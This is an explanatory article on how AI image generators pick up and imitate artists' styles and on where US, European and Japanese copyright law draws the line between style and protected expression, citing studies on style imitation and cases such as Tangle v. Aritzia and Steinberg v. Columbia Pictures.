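# Style imitation by generative models and the legal line between influence and copying

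## How image generators pick up a style, and the copyright terms needed

Style imitation by generative models means using image generators to make new pictures in the manner of a particular artist, school or studio. A style is whatever recurs across a body of work, such as palette, line, lighting and typical subjects, as distinct from any one picture in it. Image generators are machine-learning programs that turn a typed description, a supplied picture or both into a new image. They came into wide use in 2022. By November 2026, people were making 4 billion images a week with products from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

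Copyright gives authors control over particular works but leaves styles free for anyone to use. Legal disputes about imitation are therefore about who copied what, and at which step. US courts have heard much of the litigation, so most of the terms below come from US law. European, British, Japanese and Chinese law differ from US law on some of these questions.

### From captions to pictures

To train an image generator, developers first gather pictures from web pages, along with the descriptions that site owners attach to them. LAION, the collection used to train early versions of the generator Stable Diffusion, holds about 5 billion of these picture-text pairs from 3 billion web pages, as Shan, Cryan and colleagues report in *Glaze* (2023). Its compilers removed pairs with very short or ill-fitting captions but did not remove copyrighted pictures.

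Stable Diffusion uses latent diffusion, a method that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues set out in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). For each pair, the training program does the following:

1. It compresses the picture into a much smaller grid of numbers, the latent, which leaves out detail that the eye barely notices.
2. It adds random noise to the latent, anywhere from a trace to so much that nothing recognisable remains.
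3. It gives a neural network the noisy latent, the noise level and the caption (converted into numbers), and the network outputs an estimate of the noise.
4. It compares the estimate with the noise it really added, and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to shrink the error.

In symbols, training lowers the average of

$$\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\, t,\, \tau_\theta(y)) \rVert^2$$

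where $\epsilon$ is the noise added, $z_t$ the latent at noise level $t$, $y$ the caption, $\tau_\theta$ the text encoder and $\epsilon_\theta$ the network's estimate.

To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and uses the user's prompt in place of the training caption. The network estimates the noise and the program subtracts some of it, repeating this for 25 to 1,000 steps in the systems that Rombach and colleagues cite. A decoder then expands the cleaned latent into a full-size image. The program draws on the network's weights and does not look up stored pictures, but the weights sometimes retain a training picture closely enough to reproduce it, which is called memorisation.

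OpenAI's older DALL·E was a diffusion model, but OpenAI (2025) describes the generator it built into ChatGPT in March 2025 as autoregressive, which means that it produces a picture piece by piece, predicting each piece from what came before. In both designs, training links words to what the pictures labeled with them have in common.

An image generator can learn to link an artist's name to a style without anyone defining that style. For example, the training data includes many pictures by the Polish artist Greg Rutkowski that have his name in the caption and share habits of light, colour and composition. The network makes smaller errors if it favours those habits whenever his name appears, so training strengthens the link. Afterwards, including his name in a prompt can shift a picture towards those habits even when the prompt describes something he never painted.

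*How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) estimates how many training pictures an image generator needs to imitate a style. The researchers prompted three versions of Stable Diffusion with 400 names from classical art and 400 from modern art, then scored how closely the results resembled the training pictures for each name. They sorted the names by number of training pictures and took the point where the scores jumped as the threshold. In versions 1.1 and 1.5, the threshold was 112 pictures for the classical set and 198 for the modern one. In version 2.1, it was 185 and 241. An art expert who rated pictures for 20 of the styles agreed with the thresholds 95% of the time.

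These estimates come from finished models. Training many models on more or fewer pictures of the same artist would be a better test, but it was too expensive. The picture counts also depend heavily on which name is used: Gustav Adolf Mossa has 19 pictures under his full name and 15,850 under "Mossa". Verma and colleagues measured recognisable imitation across varied prompts, not memorisation of a particular picture.

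An artist does not have to be famous for an image generator to pick up their style. *Measuring the Success of Diffusion Models at Imitating Human Artists* (Casper, Guo and colleagues, 2023) tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 70 living artists who show or sell work online, each with more than 100 pictures in LAION. The model was asked for artwork by each artist, and an automatic classifier then picked the right artist from 73 labels 81% of the time. With random names in place of the artists' names, its accuracy was 8.6%, and guessing would give 1.4%. The classifier, CLIP, comes from the same family as the text encoder inside Stable Diffusion, so the result is good evidence that an artist's name leaves a detectable trace in the image, but weaker evidence of what a human viewer would notice.

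Artists' names have less effect in some later models. In *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images*, Su, Shechtman and colleagues (2025) found that the names often did little or nothing in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, even in short prompts. They suspect that the developers filtered the training data, and they note that describing the style might still work where the name does not.

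Van Gogh's name, at least, still has a strong effect. In *Beyond Starry Night*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 neutral prompts containing his name through four models, including a version of Flux. About 55% of the pictures had a swirling *Starry Night* sky that the prompts hadn't asked for, and about 17% had cypresses. Van Gogh is probably an extreme case, since Verma and colleagues counted some 213,000 Van Gogh pictures in the training data. But the experiment shows that a name can bring in motifs from particular paintings as well as a general style.

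### Four ways of asking for a style

The simplest way to request an artist's style is to type the artist's name. The user supplies only text, so the artist's pictures can affect the result only through the training data. Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and ChatGPT all take typed prompts, though a product may refuse some names. eWeek's *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend* reports that in March 2025 OpenAI began refusing requests for images in the style of a living artist. The Decoder reported that the company still permitted the styles of studios.

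Estimates of how often people use artists' names vary with the sample. In 10,000 random Midjourney prompts, Su and colleagues found one artist's name in 14.7% and several in 10.8%. Shan and colleagues put style mimicry at more than 67% of the pieces showcased on a popular sharing site, but showcased pieces are not a random sample. Adding a name changes the picture less when the prompt is long. Su and colleagues made pictures with and without the name, keeping everything else the same. For the model SDXL, the similarity between the two was 0.571 with short prompts and 0.738 with long ones, where a higher score means the pictures were more alike.

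The other three ways all use existing pictures and are together called reference-guided generation. A user can upload a style reference, a picture whose look, but not subject, the output should take on. The system converts the picture into numerical features and uses them, along with the text, to guide generation. This can work even for an artist whose pictures were not in the training data.

Midjourney has a dedicated input for style, which its help page *Style Reference* describes as carrying over colours, medium, textures or lighting, but not objects or people. A weight from 0 to 1,000 (normally 100) sets how strongly the reference counts. Adobe's *Reference images for styling* explains that Firefly users can upload a picture or choose one from a gallery. OpenAI has no separate style input. Its *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* advises numbering the uploaded pictures and giving each a role,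 such as subject, style or background. One example supplies pixel art and asks for a man on a motorcycle in the same style. Google offered a style input for its Imagen models, but its *ImagenStyleReference* carries a notice that the company is retiring those models and that developers can move to its Gemini image models, known as Nano Banana.

A user can also supply a picture as the starting image and ask for changes to it, which gives the program the picture's content as well as its style. A diffusion program can do this by partly obscuring the picture with noise, then removing the noise under the new prompt. The less noise it adds, the more of the original layout remains. The starting image may be by the artist being imitated or by the user, as in March 2025, when many people uploaded their photographs to ChatGPT and asked for them in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli.

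OpenAI's current endpoint for developers, *Create image edit*, takes one or more source pictures and a prompt. Midjourney lists an "image prompt" separately from its style reference. Adobe (2026) has added tools to Firefly that change one part of a picture without changing the rest. Firefly also gives access to GPT Image 2.6 and Nano Banana 2.1, so a picture made in Firefly may come from another company's model.

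Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of pictures, before anyone types a prompt. The result is often stored as a small add-on file called a LoRA. Shan and colleagues found that as few as 20 pieces by one artist were enough to imitate the artist's style, and that the training took 18 minutes on average on a cheap graphics card. *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2023) reports tuning 255 models on about 12 pictures each and calling up the style with a made-up code word, so the artist's name need not appear anywhere.

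In an early, much-discussed case, a Reddit user trained a model on the work of the American illustrator Hollie Mengert and released it publicly. CivitAI, an online marketplace, hosts many such models. Adobe's Firefly, a large commercial product, lets customers train custom models on their own pictures. Adobe's *Custom models overview* distinguishes style models from subject models. The company asks for at least 10 pictures and a paid plan.

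### Where a copy may arise

Between a picture on an artist's website and an imitation on someone's screen, there are five points at which a person or company may make a copy:

1. **Collecting the data.** LAION lists web addresses and captions, so whoever downloads the pictures makes the copies. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the company names public internet data, material from partners, and material from users and its own trainers as sources.
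2. **Training.** The program loads each picture into memory and converts it into a latent.
3. **The stored model.** The weights, or a LoRA file, may retain some pictures through memorisation.
4. **The uploaded reference.** The user sends a copy of a picture to the service, which processes it.
5. **The output.** The new picture may reproduce parts of a training picture or of the reference.

Developers usually do the collecting and training. With fine-tuning, a single user may go through the first three points at home in an evening.

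### The legal minimum

Section 106 of the US Copyright Act lists the exclusive rights of a copyright owner. The reproduction right covers making copies. The adaptation right covers making derivative works, which are works based on an earlier one, such as a film of a novel. Anyone else needs permission to do these things unless an exception applies.

The person who sues for infringement, the plaintiff, has to prove three elements:

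1. **Ownership** of a valid copyright in a specific work. For a US work, the owner normally has to register it with the Copyright Office before suing.
2. **Actual copying.** The defendant's picture must derive from the plaintiff's. Two people who arrive at the same picture independently do not infringe. Direct proof is rare, so plaintiffs usually show that the defendant had access to the work and that coincidence is a poor explanation for the similarities.
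3. **Substantial similarity.** The defendant must have taken enough protected expression, which is to say the original choices fixed in that particular work.

Intent is not an element, and someone who copies unknowingly can still infringe.

A defendant may answer that the copying was fair use, a defence that excuses some unpermitted copying. The defendant has to prove it, and judges weigh four factors from section 107 of the Act together:

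1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is transformative (has a further purpose or different character from the original's).
2. The nature of the copyrighted work, with creative works getting more protection than factual ones.
3. How much of the work the defendant used, and how important that part was.
4. The effect on the market for the work, or on its value.

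How much a court ruling settles depends on the stage of the lawsuit. Early on, the defendant can file a motion to dismiss. The judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they plausibly add up to a legal claim, so a plaintiff who survives the motion hasn't proved anything yet. The two sides then exchange documents and question witnesses. After that, either side can ask for summary judgment, which the judge grants if the evidence leaves no genuine dispute about any fact that matters and the law favours the side that asked. Otherwise the case goes to trial, where a jury (or a judge sitting alone) decides which version of the facts is more likely. The losing side can appeal. A trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, but a federal appeals court's published ruling binds the trial courts in its region.

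## Why copyright does not protect style

Section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act denies protection to "any idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery", whatever form an author gives it. The list doesn't mention style, but judges treat a style as an idea or concept. They rely on the idea–expression distinction, which is older than the section itself. Under that distinction, copyright covers an author's particular expression of an idea but leaves the idea free for everyone to use.

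Suppose an illustrator paints a fox asleep in a rowing boat at dusk, in flat colours with thick outlines. Her copyright covers the particular way she painted the scene, including how the fox curls up, where the boat sits against the shore and which planks catch the light. It does not cover the idea of a fox asleep in a boat, or her style, which is the flat colours, thick outlines and dusk light she uses in most of her pictures. Another artist can therefore paint a badger on a bicycle in flat colours with thick outlines without infringing her copyright, but may well infringe it by repainting her fox and boat, even in loose watercolour.

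Style can still matter in an infringement case. The outlines and colours are part of what she fixed in the fox picture, so a court can consider them when it compares the whole picture with another. In *Whitehead v. CBS/Viacom* (2004), a federal court in Washington, D.C. said that similar writing styles may add to the overall similarity of two works, but that copyright does not protect a style "standing alone". The case is one of several that support the account of style in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1* (2024), a report by the U.S. Copyright Office, which registers copyrights and advises Congress.

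### The rule in two cases

The Cubism example that lawyers often cite comes from a dispute about statues of children. In *Dave Grossman Designs, Inc. v. Bortin* (1972), heard in a federal court in Illinois, a company with copyrights on ten statues by the sculptor Ann Entis sued the makers of ten rival statues. Entis's statues had a recognisable type of face, and she had explained in the magazine *Ceramics Monthly* how to sculpt it. The defendants argued that this put the facial features in the public domain and made the copyrights invalid. Judge Will disagreed. He wrote that the company had never owned the "dominant features" of Entis's work, only the copyrights on ten statues, each different enough from her earlier ones to count as original.

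The judge also thought that both sides had misread the law. The company seemed to believe that it owned Entis's general way of sculpting faces, and the defendants that they could copy part of a statue as long as they put it in a new setting. He gave the example of Picasso, who might have a copyright on a Cubist portrait of three women. Another artist "may paint a picture of any subject in the Cubist motif", including three women, without "substantially" copying Picasso's "specific expression of his idea".

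This passage was an observation, not the ground of the decision. Judge Will refused to rule on infringement without a trial, and he wrote four years before Congress enacted section 102(b). Later judges have still cited him, as in *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures*, a dispute over a film poster. Cubism is also an easy example, because several painters developed it together and it had decades of followers by 1972. The style of Entis's faces was one person's own, which is much closer to what living illustrators now complain about.

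A more recent case shows that the outcome can depend on what a judge chooses to call a style. The toy company Tangle makes sculptures from 17 or 18 identical tubular segments, each a quarter of a ring, joined in a closed loop that people can twist into different poses. In 2023 the clothing chain Aritzia decorated its shop windows with much larger pink chrome sculptures made of 18 segments of the same shape. Tangle sued, and its lawyer said at a hearing that any configuration of 17 or 18 equal segments that moved in the same way would infringe.

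In *Tangle Inc. v. Aritzia, Inc.* (2023), trial judge Jeffrey White dismissed Tangle's copyright claim because he thought the company was trying to copyright a style. He wrote, "Style, no matter how creative, is an idea". Without defined limits, the claim amounted to asking him to "pin jelly to the wall". He added that there are only so many ways to build a sculpture from segments like Tangle's, so only a virtually identical one would infringe.

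The Copyright Office quoted the sentence about style in its report. In January 2025, however, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed the judge's copyright ruling in *Tangle, Inc. v. Aritzia, Inc.* It restated section 102(b) and never discussed style. The court accepted that anyone might be free to use the number of segments, their shape or their joints individually, but Tangle could protect its "selection and arrangement" of those elements. The court thought that a sculptor had many other numbers, shapes and proportions to choose from, so Tangle had to allege only substantial similarity, not near-identity.

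That decision came on a motion to dismiss, so it didn't establish that Aritzia infringed, and the judges allowed that fuller evidence might show a narrow range of choices. They saw a design that takes many poses rather than the family of objects with a common look that Judge White had seen, but they didn't say he was wrong about style in general.

The appeal decision probably helps illustrators only slightly. Nobody can twist a painting into a new painting, so a manner that recurs across separate pictures still differs from a movable sculpture. But under the decision, a plaintiff can describe part of what people casually call style by listing a combination of choices and pointing to them in a particular work. Tangle didn't do this for its other claim, a trademark-type claim that customers recognised its products by their look. It supplied photographs but no full list of elements, and it lost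 that claim in both courts.

### The case for leaving style free

The argument for the rule rests on three premises:

1. Styles are shared material that artists build on.
2. Exclusive rights in styles would stop later artists from making new work.
3. Nobody can say where a style begins and ends, so nobody could tell what such a right covered.

*Not All Similarities Are Created Equal* (2024) groups style with ideas, functions and methods as building blocks for new works. Authors always adapt something that already exists, and copyright law encourages them to use these building blocks. Google made a similar point to the U.S. Copyright Office, calling the public domain a "cultural commons" from which all artists can take inspiration.

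Elements that recur across an artist's work are not necessarily free for anyone to use. Copyright already protects original combinations of ordinary elements within a single work. Sobel (2024) goes further in *Elements of Style*. He calls the slogan "You can't copyright style" meaningless at best and more likely wrong, because some of what people call style is copyrightable. In a passage that the Copyright Office quotes as a contrary view, he adds that courts regularly protect interests that span several works. For example, a court may protect a fictional character across a series of films.

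Sobel is persuasive about the features of a single picture, but his argument is harder to extend to a style visible only across many pictures. A protected character keeps a stable set of traits from film to film, while a style may have no element that appears in every picture. The copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson told the Copyright Office that a style visible only across several works is "far too abstract" for copyright. Unlike Sobel, she also doubted that protecting the stylistic features of individual works could fit with section 102(b).

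If copyright covered style, it would block later artists. US copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, so if an illustrator settled on her style at 25 and died at 85, her style would be protected for 130 years. Anyone else working in it would need permission, even for subjects she had never painted. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, warned the Copyright Office that restricting something as elusive as a style would narrow what people may lawfully express. Individual artists wouldn't necessarily own these rights, either. Studios usually own the copyright in what their employees draw, so a studio could use a style right against a freelancer who had learned to draw by copying its films.

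The main objection to this rule is that it took shape when imitation was slow. A human imitator needed years of practice and then hours or days for each picture, which limited the damage even without legal protection. Several people made this argument to the U.S. Copyright Office, which says image generators can produce a virtually unlimited supply of work evoking a particular artist. One anonymous artist reported that on 29 November 2023, the top Google result for the American artist Kelly McKernan was an AI-generated imitation. The Authors Guild asked for a way to stop others from exploiting an author's "recognizable style".

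Imitating a style now takes less effort, as Shan and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments showed, so defences of the rule based on imitation being difficult no longer work. But the objection is a better argument for addressing mass imitation than for creating property rights in styles. A style right would restrict art students as much as operators of image generators, even though imitation takes students almost as much effort as before. The law could instead consider market dilution (the number of imitations and the sales they displace) or whether buyers were misled. Most of the evidence the Office received about lost sales was testimony and prediction rather than measurement.

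Lemley (2024) argues in *How Generative AI Turns Copyright Upside Down* that generative AI strains the idea–expression distinction. As software produces more of the finished expression, people's creativity increasingly goes into asking the right questions. Copyright has traditionally rewarded the work of producing the expression. If that work becomes easy, the law will protect the part that matters less and leave the more creative part unprotected. This is a reason to rethink what copyright is for, but it applies to a clever plot or an unusual subject as much as to style.

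William Patry's treatise on copyright, which the Copyright Office cites, says that if an artist claimed a style apart from any particular work, it would be difficult or impossible to determine the scope of protection. A jury would have no single original to compare with the alleged copy. Copyright already has some vague boundaries, and Judge Will described substantial similarity as a "vague line" that courts have to define case by case, but a jury deciding that question at least has two works to compare.

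Sobel argues that style is hard for courts to handle because it is the form of expression least open to analytical dissection and most likely to evoke intuitions that people can't put into words. Image generators are built to identify and reproduce just that kind of similarity. He treats this as a hard problem for the existing test. The difficulty also gives some support to the rule against protecting style, because judges who struggle with style as one element of a comparison would have even less to go on if it were the only element.

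### Measuring whether a style has edges

A computer program should be able to sort unfamiliar pictures by artist only if artists' styles have some identifiable limits. In *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Moayeri, Basu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a program could do so, using about 91,000 paintings from the online collection WikiArt by 372 artists with at least 100 works each. They trained a classifier called DeepMatch on 80% of the paintings and tried it on others they had held back.

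DeepMatch named the right artist for 72.8% of individual paintings. The researchers then pooled its answers for each artist's paintings and required at least half to name the same artist. By this measure, it recognised 89.3% of the artists, or about 332 of the 372. One it missed was Palma il Giovane, whose work differs only slightly from that of other Italian Renaissance painters.

This kind of classifier provides no reasons for its answers, so the team built a second one, TagMatch, that does. It labels each painting with terms from a vocabulary of 260, such as "sharp angles" or "broad brushwork", then searches for combinations that appear in at least three works by one artist and are rare among the others. TagMatch's top answer was right for 61.6% of the artists, and the right name was in its top five for 82.5%, which made it much less accurate than the first classifier. When three online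 workers judged whether a label fitted a picture, all three agreed in only 51% of cases.

The team then tested imitations by giving three early image generators (two versions of Stable Diffusion and a model called OpenJourney) the titles of real paintings and the artists' names. On average, DeepMatch matched the results to the intended artist for only 20.2% of the 372 artists. It recognised 16 artists in at least 75% of the pictures generated to imitate them. These included Van Gogh, Monet and Renoir, as well as two artists who were alive at the time, Cindy Sherman and Jacek Yerka.

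That 20% is far below the 81% that Casper and colleagues reported for living artists in Stable Diffusion, but the two studies used different tests. Casper and colleagues' classifier matched single pictures to written labels. DeepMatch was trained on the paintings themselves, chose among many more artists and counted a match only when half the pictures in a set agreed. Casper and colleagues also studied digital artists and simply asked the model for their artwork, while the DeepMatch study used mostly museum painters and prompted with specific titles. The share of artists whose style a model can imitate therefore depends heavily on how researchers measure it, and the gap doesn't show that either team made a mistake.

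The choice of living artists doesn't seem to explain the high figure. When Casper and colleagues repeated their test with the 250 artists who had the most pictures in the training data, the classifier was right 81.2% of the time.

They ran a second test that used real pictures instead of names. For each of the 70 artists, they took the top Google Images result and measured its similarity to 10 imitations of that artist and 690 imitations of the others. For 63 artists, the real picture was significantly closer to the artist's own imitations. When the researchers shuffled the real pictures among the artists, about 16 of the 70 still matched. Shared subjects or techniques may account for some of those false matches. The difference between 63 and 16 is large, but the test used only one real picture per artist, which is a small sample of their style.

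Studies such as the one by Verma and colleagues estimate how many pictures a model needs to imitate a style recognisably. They are less useful for drawing boundaries around a style because they don't show which new pictures would fall inside it.

Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Imitation to Innovation*, try to draw the line explicitly. Their system, ArtBulb, is meant to tell people who make AI-generated art whether they have a style of their own. It compares their pictures with 364,297 works by 2,785 artists, including film and game illustrators, children's book artists and Chinese painters as well as artists from WikiArt. A program converts each picture into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures lie close together. Two of the system's conditions for a distinct style are:

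$$\frac{1}{|C|^2}\sum_{i,j}\lVert f(A_i)-f(A_j)\rVert^2 \le 0.60^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{i,j}\lVert f(A_i)-f(H_j)\rVert \ge 0.25$$

Here $A_i$ and $A_j$ are pictures in the candidate style, $C$ is the group they form, $H_j$ is a human artist's picture outside that group, and $f$ converts pictures into numbers. The left-hand condition keeps the group together, and the right-hand one separates it from other artists' pictures. A third condition requires groupings based on written descriptions to agree reasonably well with groupings based on the pictures.

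This boundary is real but odd, because pictures within a style may be about 0.60 apart on average (by root mean square), while an outsider's picture need be only 0.25 away. A picture can therefore be closer to someone else's work than to other pictures in its own style. The researchers chose the thresholds, and a court would need a legal reason for preferring 0.25 to 0.20 or 0.40. Their reference collection also can't be used to estimate how common distinct styles are, because they kept only groups in which one artist had made more than half of the works.

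### What a match proves in law

In Moayeri and colleagues' study, a classifier could recognize most of the 372 painters by patterns in paintings it had never processed before. This refutes the claim that individual styles are too vague to identify.

A stylistic match can also help show actual copying. A plaintiff could use a test like that of Casper and colleagues, with random names as a control, as circumstantial evidence that a developer trained on her work. This evidence wouldn't be conclusive, since a model might have learned her style from other people's imitations captioned with her name.

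Substantial similarity differs from similarity of style because the law compares one work with another. Moayeri and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 2 for about 1,500 Van Gogh paintings by title. The results were rarely close to duplicates, but Van Gogh's style kept appearing. Images can therefore score high for style while copying very little of any particular painting.

Classifiers can also succeed by using features that copyright does not protect. One of TagMatch's signatures for the French painter Gustave Loiseau is the combination "landscape, simple colors, impressionistic". None of the other 371 artists in the collection shares that signature, but no court would give Loiseau control of simply coloured Impressionist landscapes. For the Dutch painter Salomon van Ruysdael, one signature is boats, Dutch influences and smooth texture. These combinations are unique only among the artists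 the researchers happened to include. If they added another painter of Dutch boats, Van Ruysdael might lose that signature even though his paintings had not changed.

Patry's difficulty therefore remains, in a narrower form. Programs can often identify which artist on a list a group of pictures most resembles, but they can't determine how different a new artist's work must be before the resemblance stops mattering, which a property right in style would require.

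Software like TagMatch could still be useful as expert evidence. In its Tangle decision, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit warned against dismissing claims too early for lack of similarity, because most judges aren't trained in the art form at issue and may need experts. An expert could use such software to describe what two pictures have in common, but would have to examine a particular copyrighted picture rather than an artist's whole body of work, and disregard features that anyone may use.

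### Proposals to give style a place in copyright

Casper and colleagues suggest that decisions about copyright liability should take into account a model's capacity to imitate an artist, though they stress that they don't want to automate findings of infringement. They argue that a system may go through several rounds of training, which makes it hard to trace a picture back to its data, whereas anyone with access to the model can test what it produces. However, copyright forbids acts such as reproducing a work, and the ability to imitate someone isn't one of those acts. A capacity test might help a court decide where to look for copying, but making capacity itself a ground of liability would amount to protecting style.

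Moayeri and colleagues treat artistic infringement as a question about sets of pictures instead of pairs. They suggest that the law may lack protection for style partly because there was no pressing need for it before, and they offer two classifiers, one holistic and one analytical, to show that a style is unique. Comparing sets would answer the complaint that style is invisible in any one picture, but it would also remove the main limit on a plaintiff's claim, the requirement that she identify the work the defendant took from.

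Jia and colleagues propose that an AI-generated picture should qualify for copyright only if it belongs to a consistent style that differs from existing artists' styles and if it accurately reflects the prompt. US law has never required this of human artists. Judge Will found Entis's ten statues original even though they closely resembled her earlier ones. ArtBulb's own sample report uses more traditional reasoning. It finds that a user's pictures share a palette with paintings by Hans Hofmann, but rates the risk of infringement as low because the compositions and forms are different.

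Sobel's position needs the least new law, since he argues that courts already protect some of what people call style. Its best version would probably require an artist to list the features she claims and show where they occur together in a particular work. That would help an artist with a distinctive and repeatable combination of choices, but do little for one whose style is a general feeling of light and atmosphere.

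### The Copyright Office's conclusion, and the law elsewhere

The U.S. Copyright Office considered artistic style in the first part of its report on AI, published in July 2024. That part mainly covers digital replicas, which are realistic imitations of a person's voice or appearance, and recommends a new federal law against distributing them without permission. Commenters had asked for protection against imitation of style as well. The Office took their concerns seriously and said that "appropriate remedies should be available", but it recommended leaving style out of the new law "at this time".

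The Copyright Office said that copyright in style would conflict with section 102(b), and that the elements of a style are usually hard to define separately from a particular work. It also saw policy reasons against property-like rights in style, and thought that existing laws on unfair competition, false association and the commercial use of a person's identity might deal with deceptive imitation. It noted that Adobe had proposed a narrower right against intentional, commercial impersonation of an artist's style with AI tools. The Office said it may revisit its conclusion if existing protections prove inadequate.

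The Office did see some role for copyright. An output made "in the style of" someone can infringe if it also reproduces protected elements of a particular work, and training on an artist's own works to imitate them may sometimes support a claim. The report is advice to Congress and doesn't bind courts. The Office is also fairly tentative about other laws, conceding that the law on style as part of a person's identity is "not fully developed". Laws against deception are hard to apply to a seller who openly labels a picture as an AI-generated imitation.

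The same basic distinction applies in Europe and Japan. TRIPS, the intellectual property agreement that binds World Trade Organization members, extends copyright to expressions but not to ideas. In *Levola Hengelo* (2018), the EU's Court of Justice refused copyright in the taste of a cheese because people must be able to identify a protected work with enough precision and objectivity. Pictures easily meet that requirement, but a style claimed separately from any picture would be much harder to identify that way.

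Japan's Copyright Act protects the creative expression of thoughts or feelings. In its 2024 guidance on AI, Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs treats an artist's style as an idea, which others may use. But the agency adds that when a model is fine-tuned on a small set of one creator's works, those works may share creative expression as well as a style, and a generated picture that reproduces the shared expression can infringe.

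## When a picture in someone's style copies protected expression

An AI-generated picture in someone's style infringes copyright if it also copies enough protected expression from a particular work. To decide this, US judges and juries compare the two pictures and try to disregard the elements that copyright doesn't protect. Some courts disregard more than others, which largely determines how much a similar style counts toward infringement.

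Courts treat this comparison separately from the question of actual copying. In *Opinion and Order in TufAmerica Inc. v. Universal Music Publishing Inc* (2025), a dispute over two songs, a New York federal judge limited the comparison to the earlier song's "protectable elements".

Actual copying can be fairly easy to allege against an AI company. Saul Ewing's *Class of Authors Can Pursue Copyright Infringement Claims Against OpenAI in SDNY* describes a ruling in a suit over ChatGPT's text. The judge accepted the allegation of actual copying because the plaintiffs said that OpenAI had access to their books and that ChatGPT's output was based on them. Most of the opinion was about similarity. Judges sometimes skip the question of copying. Loeb & Loeb's *Freeman v. Deebs-Elkenaney* (2026) describes a dispute over the *Crave* fantasy novels in which the court assumed access and some similarities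 that suggest copying, and examined only whether the similarity was substantial.

### Filtering out what anyone may use

A court first sets aside ideas. It also sets aside *scènes à faire*, the elements standard for a subject or genre, such as a shootout in a Western. Under the merger doctrine, it disregards expression that is one of very few ways to convey an idea. *Ghibli, Ghiblification, Copyright and Style*, by the non-profit authors' group Authors Alliance, argues that these rules leave much of what people call style free for anyone to use, including the bright colours of children's books and the large, expressive features of cartoon faces.

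Suppose someone types the illustrator's name into an image generator, asks for a fox asleep in a boat, and gets a picture that looks like her painting of a fox asleep in a rowing boat. Copyright protects the particular way she painted the scene, including how she combined its details with her colours. It doesn't protect the idea of a sleeping fox, the pointed ears and bushy tail that come from nature, the orange sky that is standard for dusk, or her flat colours and thick outlines as a general manner. If the new picture shows a differently curled fox in a boat seen from above, the two may share almost nothing protected, even though her fans would recognise her style at once.

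Any picture can be broken down into elements that anyone is free to use, so filtering out all of them could leave nothing to protect. Courts therefore also protect an original combination of ordinary elements, as the Ninth Circuit did for Tangle's sculptures.

### The extrinsic and intrinsic tests

The Ninth Circuit, whose region includes California and many AI companies, divides the comparison into two tests, and the plaintiff has to pass both.

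- **Extrinsic test.** The judge breaks the works into parts, filters out the unprotected ones and compares the rest objectively, sometimes with help from experts. For pictures, the parts include composition, shapes, colours and their arrangement.
- **Intrinsic test.** The jury considers each work as a whole, without experts, and decides whether an ordinary reasonable person would find the two substantially similar in "total concept and feel".

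A judge can end a case early if the works fail the extrinsic test, but normally leaves the intrinsic test to the jury. In *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg*, a case about a tattoo, judges on the court sharply questioned the intrinsic test in separate concurring opinions, and Debevoise's *Copyright's Big Year* (2026) suggests that a larger panel of the court may reconsider it.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court whose region includes New York, judges similarity from the viewpoint of an ordinary observer. If a work mixes protected and unprotected elements, the observer has to be "more discerning" and try to ignore the unprotected ones. But courts there also consider the works' total concept and feel rather than just adding up the matching parts.

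The phrase "total concept and feel" comes from *Roth Greeting Cards v. United Card Co.* (1970), a Ninth Circuit case about greeting cards whose short, commonplace messages were not protected on their own. The court still found infringement because the rival's cards combined similar characters, moods, messages and layouts, and so had the same total concept and feel.

Comparing the "total concept and feel" of two pictures can protect a good combination of elements that filtering would destroy. It also lets style count toward infringement, because palette, line and mood are much of what makes two pictures feel alike, and jurors who compare whole pictures can't easily disregard a shared style. The phrase is also awkward because section 102(b) excludes concepts from protection. In the Ninth Circuit, the extrinsic test limits the problem, because a plaintiff who can show only a shared feel should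 lose before the case reaches a jury.

### The New Yorker cover and the film poster

A famous 1976 cover of *The New Yorker* by the American artist Saul Steinberg shows a New Yorker's view of the world, with a few blocks of Manhattan in detail and everything beyond the Hudson River reduced to a few strips. Columbia Pictures later advertised *Moscow on the Hudson*, a comedy about a Russian who defects in New York, with a poster that looks across Manhattan towards Moscow. Steinberg sued, and in *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc* (1987), Judge Stanton of the federal trial court in New York compared the two pictures in unusual detail and ruled for him without a trial.

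| Element | What the pictures share or change | How the judge treated it |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | A city dweller's self-centred map of the world | Free for anyone to use |
| Viewpoint | A bird's-eye view down a wide two-way street, across two avenues to a river | Protected, because most such streets in New York are one-way and an artist could choose another view |
| Level of detail | About four detailed blocks, then less and less detail | Counted as a similarity |
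| Sky and horizon | A thin blue wash at the top and a red band at the horizon | Counted, although Columbia called it a traditional Japanese technique |
| Street furniture and traffic | Cars, lamp posts and water towers | Expected in any New York street, but Columbia had copied how Steinberg drew them |
| Buildings | Similar shapes, windows and ornaments, sometimes in new places | Strong evidence, because Steinberg had invented his buildings |
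| Shadows and streetlight | The same oddities and mistakes | "Meticulously imitated" |
| Hand lettering | Childlike, spiky capitals | Explicable only as copying |
| Magazine typeface | The typeface associated with *The New Yorker* | Not protected, but it strengthened the impression of copying |
| Additions | Three film characters, landmarks and a detailed Moscow | No excuse for what Columbia took |

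The judge began with the "striking stylistic relationship" between the posters and called style "one ingredient of 'expression'". Authors Alliance fairly concludes that he gave Steinberg's style significant weight. But the other evidence was strong enough that Steinberg would probably have won without the similarity in style. Columbia's art director, Kevin Nolan, had bought Steinberg's poster, hung it in his office and told the artist he hired to use it for a more recognisably New York look. The artist admitted using the front of one building.

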